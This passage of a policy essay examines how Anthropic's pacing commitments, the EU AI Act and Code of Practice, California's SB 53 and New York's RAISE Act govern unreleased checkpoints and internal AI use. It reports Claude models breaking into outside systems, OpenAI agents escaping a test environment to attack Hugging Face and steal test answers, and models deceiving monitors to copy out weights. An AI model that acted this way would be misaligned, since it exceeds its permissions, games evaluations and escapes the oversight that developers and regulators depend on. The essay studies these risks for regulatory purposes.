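The first is a delay of at least six weeks, until January, in pre-training Anthropic's next model, partly to protect weights better. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running sensitive models. The Straits Times adds that staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in internal systems. A restricted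 cluster protects every checkpoint of a run only if it is ready when the run begins, so the timing makes sense. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that he still calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

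The second measure is an experimental 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic promises not to use a new model for research on improving future models for 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Other uses are allowed during that time.

How this applies to a snapshot isn't clear. Staff had access to versions of Mythos Preview for up to six weeks before Anthropic had a final one. If the company may use snapshots for capabilities research during training, a 14-day pause after training achieves very little. A stricter reading would forbid such research with any version until 14 days after training. That would be a serious restriction, but training often has no clear end, as when Ai2 continued its reinforcement-learning run after releasing Olmo 3 Think.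 Counting 14 days from the first usable snapshot would avoid this problem, as long as a much better snapshot restarted the count.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Unlike readers of a system card, these evaluators could in principle see how staff use a snapshot before a release.

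Amodei goes further in his proposals for US law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block internal training and use, as well as releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

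Requiring an assessment at the start of training would be a major change for intermediate checkpoints, because the developer would have to decide how to protect them before the first one existed. Anthropic's policy doesn't require such an early assessment. The company could add the requirement in a new version without waiting for Congress, but a voluntary commitment wouldn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop a training run.

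Critics mostly think the delays are too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would postpone the full automation of AI research. The median estimate was about two months for a wait of 60 to 90 days and about two weeks for a 14-day wait. The six-week pre-training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. These figures are very uncertain, and the two-month figure assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A wait that applied only to named models, not the snapshots between them, would have a smaller effect.

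Häggström, who wants companies to stop even if their rivals don't, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of Claude would gain a total of 84 days. He objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait but won't adopt it unless his competitors do too. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and Amodei argues that even a short one gives researchers a chance to study a model before it contributes to its successor. The second defence is more persuasive, because the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed problems that staff discovered within weeks. A 14-day wait could make a real difference if Anthropic uses it for testing and counts from when a snapshot is first good enough to use.

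## What the law requires for weights that have not been released

A company can weaken its own safety policy by publishing a new version, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it can't change a law that way. However, most AI law grew out of product rules, which apply once a product reaches the market, and most intermediate checkpoints never reach the market. The European Union has gone furthest in extending its rules to cover training. In the United States, the main law is California's SB 53.

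### The EU's exclusion for models in development

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. These providers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

However, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Taken alone, this exception would cover nearly every intermediate checkpoint, and a developer would have no duty under the Act to test or secure a model until its release.

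The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, it counts as the same model. The Commission chose this approach because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The periodic saves, candidate snapshots and helpful-only versions of a released model therefore count as that model, and the duties to assess risk and maintain security apply throughout its lifecycle.

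The two texts are consistent if the exception covers only models that never reach the market. That is the most sensible reading, but it isn't settled, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A developer doesn't know during training whether it will release the model, so if it hopes to, it has to act as if the duties already apply.

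It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies another way the Act could apply. The Act also covers AI systems, meaning models combined with other software, that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. A coding agent with access to company servers would normally count as one. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover using AI to speed up commercial model development. Both grounds for applying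 the Act are plausible, though they are weaker if all the staff who use the model are outside the EU.

Two of the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased internal research model. The Act applies more clearly to the checkpoint, although it was the older and less capable of the two. Anthropic later released Opus 4.6, so under the guidelines the Act covers its early checkpoint. The Act covers the research model only if it came from the same pre-training run as a released model or if its internal use counts.

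The Commission should at least hear about large runs early. A provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass $10^{25}$ operations, and under the guidelines the provider should make its estimate before the run starts. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the largest Llama 3 needed about

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^9) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

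A run of this size passes the threshold about a quarter of the way through. The developer would have to notify the Commission before the first checkpoint existed. On a strict reading, though, the security and testing duties start only when the model passes the threshold. They would then also cover any earlier checkpoints still in storage.

### The Code's duties for stored weights

The Act requires only "adequate" cybersecurity. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The Code is voluntary, but following it can help a company show that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security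 chapter. Meta signed nothing, so it has to show compliance another way.

The Code's protections apply to "unreleased model parameters", which includes intermediate checkpoints. Among other things, signatories undertake to:

- keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store parameters
- set up alerts for copying to devices that the company doesn't manage
- encrypt parameters in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
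- authorise each person and program with access, and check these permissions at least every six months
- run background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change the weights
- check training data for signs of tampering.

These duties last until the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them, so archived checkpoints remain covered. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase in protection as a model becomes more capable.

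The security measures must be able to stop insiders, as well as outside attackers comparable to ten professionals with several months and €1 million. This is almost the same as RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), one level below what Anthropic recommends for some models.

The registry lists storage locations rather than individual files, so a single entry might be a system holding one checkpoint or several thousand. This is reasonable as a defence against theft but less helpful to an investigator who wants to know whether a particular checkpoint still exists.

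The six-month interval for checking access is also long compared with the life of a snapshot. Anthropic had a final version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using an early one. Someone who had access by mistake could have used every version in between before the first check was due.

The chapter does not require developers to keep any weights. Signatories must keep records of a serious incident for at least five years, but they can delete the checkpoint involved once they have finished with it.

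### Light tests in training and a full assessment before release

The Code has two levels of testing. During development, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as a date, an amount of compute, a stage of training or a change in who can use the model. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation.

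Developers must carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, reduces them and repeats the process. Outside evaluators normally have to take part. All evaluators need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

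Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview would easily fit the lighter level. A signatory can therefore give a snapshot to its whole staff after one day of testing, unless the results or an incident suggest that more is needed. The Code also forbids a company to keep developing or using a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

The gap between the two levels makes sense for periodic saves that nobody uses, but it is harder to justify for a snapshot that the company uses in its own agents. The Code already lists user access as a possible trigger. It could also make first internal use a compulsory trigger and set a minimum standard for the tests.

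The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a detailed report by the time a model reaches the market. The report must describe the versions that the company has made available or used, so it may cover an important snapshot, but not before that snapshot is used or made available. Kwon and Casper point out that for a model that stays internal, the office mainly receives the company's general safety framework.

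### The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one

A model is exempt from the Code's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Securing such a model would achieve little, because people could download a better one. For this comparison, "model" means a single version, although in most of the Code it can cover many versions together. The exemption can therefore apply to some checkpoints in a training run and not to others.

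Suppose a training run leaves 54 daily checkpoints, and the one from day 40 is the first to match the best open model. The 39 earlier checkpoints are exempt, so the developer could keep them on an ordinary server. The last 15 need full protection. But if a short cooldown could raise the day 30 checkpoint to the open model's level, the ten exempt checkpoints from days 30 to 39 would be more useful to a thief than their scores indicate. Olmo 3's late jump in maths suggests that such gains are realistic.

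It is also unclear whether a checkpoint counts as "inferior" if it is worse overall but better at one dangerous skill. Each time someone publishes a stronger open model, more old checkpoints become exempt. This is mostly reasonable, since a thief would gain less from them, but old weights might still reveal how the developer trains its models.

A developer that expects to overtake the open models can avoid these problems by protecting the whole training run from the start. The Code comes close to requiring this, because signatories must plan their security around expected as well as current capabilities. But weaker models are exempt from the commitment that includes this requirement. The exemption doesn't affect the duties to test models and report incidents.

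### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest Llama 3 model would not qualify. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or modification by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company that described weak measures and followed them would comply. The advantage is that a published promise becomes enforceable. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

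SB 53 also covers internal use directly. Companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from it, and they must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law doesn't define. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. If a company reports quarterly, its staff could start and stop using a snapshot between one summary and the next.

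Read literally, the definition of a frontier model excludes checkpoints from early in training. A company that starts a run planned for $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations is a frontier developer from the first day, because it intends to pass the threshold of $10^{26}$. But a checkpoint saved during the first quarter of the run was trained with fewer operations than that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a particular problem for intermediate checkpoints because customers and outside researchers rarely see them.

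### A stolen checkpoint that has injured no one

Imagine that a contractor copies a nearly finished checkpoint and sells it to a foreign government, and that nobody has yet come to harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's copy has four categories:

- unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
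- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous actions by a model
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The theft fits none of these categories, so the developer doesn't have to report it. The same would be true if someone stole the final weights. The last category might apply if the model, rather than a person, had copied the weights out by deceiving its monitors.

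Late amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The law's section on whistleblowers has a wider definition, which also includes damage to or loss of property. A theft of weights could well meet this wider definition, but the definition only helps decide which employees are protected and doesn't create a duty to report the theft.

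The Code, by contrast, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement, even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches include the removal of weights by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

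| Event | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a checkpoint and nobody is injured | Report within 5 days | No report required |
| Someone uses a stolen checkpoint and a person dies as a result | Report the theft within 5 days and the death within 10 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if more deaths are imminent |
| A model in testing breaks into another company and nobody is injured | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious | Report only if the deception or catastrophic-risk category applies |

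The last row refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by KQED. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the incident was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

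OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A news item by the digital-wallet company Cobo reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both changes would help with intermediate checkpoints, but a theft of weights might still not have to be reported unless it caused death or injury. The simplest way to fix this would be to remove that condition.

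### New York, federal and Chinese rules

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Kwon and Casper find the amended version nearly identical to SB 53 on internal use, including the quarterly summaries and the undefined word "extensively". It differs in three main ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Large developers must register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. The Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

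Registration before development is useful because the state learns which companies are training frontier models before they release anything, though not which models or checkpoints they have. The Act also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

The United States had no federal AI safety statute as of August 2026, according to the blogger Goryachev. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two senators introduced in 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights. It would ban non-compliant deployment only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill has no means of enforcement for purely internal models. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by requiring a risk assessment when training or internal use begins.

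China's main rules on generative AI, interim measures from 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The measures therefore largely do not cover a Chinese developer's unreleased checkpoints.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to its public help page, it can request information, require access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It still prefers to start with informal technical talks. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can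 now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that these requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models attacked outside organisations. The two companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

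*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Whether it covered OpenAI's pre-release model during the attack depends on how the exclusion is read. The Act covered the model if the Commission's view of the lifecycle is right and OpenAI intended the model for the EU market, but not if the exclusion means what it appears to mean when read alone. A court may eventually have to decide, and its ruling would affect every intermediate checkpoint.

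In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall affects only models that customers already have. For a checkpoint on the developer's own servers, the useful powers are requesting information, testing the model and ordering better protection, all of which require expert staff. Soares reports that in July the AI Office had 38 people on its safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team.

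### Whether internal use should count as deployment

Kwon and Casper define "internal deployment" as the internal use of a system once it is doing useful work. Most intermediate checkpoints don't meet this definition, but a snapshot that writes code for the company does.

Some argue that unreleased AI systems need at least as much oversight as released ones. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access to servers, code and other AI systems. Companies also use them to help build the next models. When a public model misbehaves, users, journalists and outside researchers may notice, whereas regulators learn about an internal model mostly from the company. In other risky industries, regulators get involved before a product launches. US nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing.

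The criticism of periodic reviews applies especially well to checkpoints. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools every day in February. Each change may seem too minor to report, yet by March the model could be much more capable. Under the Code, SB 53 and RAISE, the company largely decides which changes matter.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, turn this into a list of questions for companies. They also include models that are available to the public, as long as the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. They would start with four questions:

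- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The last question is particularly relevant to checkpoints because an unreviewed change to the training process can affect every later version.

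Disclosure has drawbacks. A report could reveal a new training run to competitors months before release. It could also show that a company has moved computing power to internal research, which could encourage rivals to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Companies may also look less closely for problems if they have to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. This addresses most of the concern about trade secrets, but it addresses the security concern less well because a regulator's files on several companies' safeguards would be worth stealing.

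Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work of reporting to come at the start, when a company builds an inventory of its internal models, but they don't estimate how much staff time reporting would take. An inventory of every checkpoint would take far more work and be mostly useless, so the rule needs a sensible cut-off for which checkpoints to include.

Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to set the point at which a rule applies. It could apply once a model does work the company relies on or gains access to sensitive systems. This follows the risk closely, but regulators would have trouble checking it. It could instead apply after a fixed amount of use, which is easier to verify. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so with 100 billion weights in use, a limit of $10^{22}$ operations allows 50 billion tokens. Staff and agents using 10 billion tokens a day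 would reach that limit in five days. A limit of $10^{23}$ operations would take them 50 days to reach, by which time a newer snapshot might have replaced the one in use. Access to company systems is the better test for snapshots, since the damage can happen on the first day.

Most of the objections concern how much to disclose and to whom, and they aren't a good reason to exempt a snapshot from safety rules just because its users are employees. The case for applying those rules is much weaker for checkpoints that only researchers use, in isolated tests, and rules that treated these as deployed would slow useful safety work.

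Checking the reports would still be difficult. Charnock and colleagues think that companies have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record. That seems optimistic, since outsiders have little to compare the record with. A recent METR assessment is more encouraging, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

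### Who is legally answerable

The AI Act and SB 53 both make the company legally responsible. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model, so its responsibility begins before the first checkpoint. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be $300 million for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion.

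A developer remains responsible for its weights after sending them to a partner. SB 53 requires the developer's framework to cover theft and tampering by external parties, and it doesn't treat a firm that only hosts the model as a frontier developer. If a partner lost a checkpoint, the developer would have to answer to the state for its own precautions, while the partner would mainly answer to the developer under their contract.

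Neither law makes a named officer personally liable for a checkpoint. The Code comes closest to naming a responsible officer. Its suggested arrangement makes a senior executive, such as the head of research, responsible for managing the risks, and another executive, with no role in research or products, responsible for monitoring them. A board committee or another independent body oversees both. Lower-level managers can be responsible for particular areas, so a company could, but need not, name one person for each training run. In any case, the company pays the fines. Kwon and Casper suggest that one way to strengthen enforcement is to make executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting their internal systems.

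A model that never leaves the company may have no one responsible for it under the AI Act. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A company that only uses a model internally isn't its provider, however capable the model is, unless that use counts as placing it on the market. In California, the same company would still have to follow its published framework and report on the risks of using the model internally.
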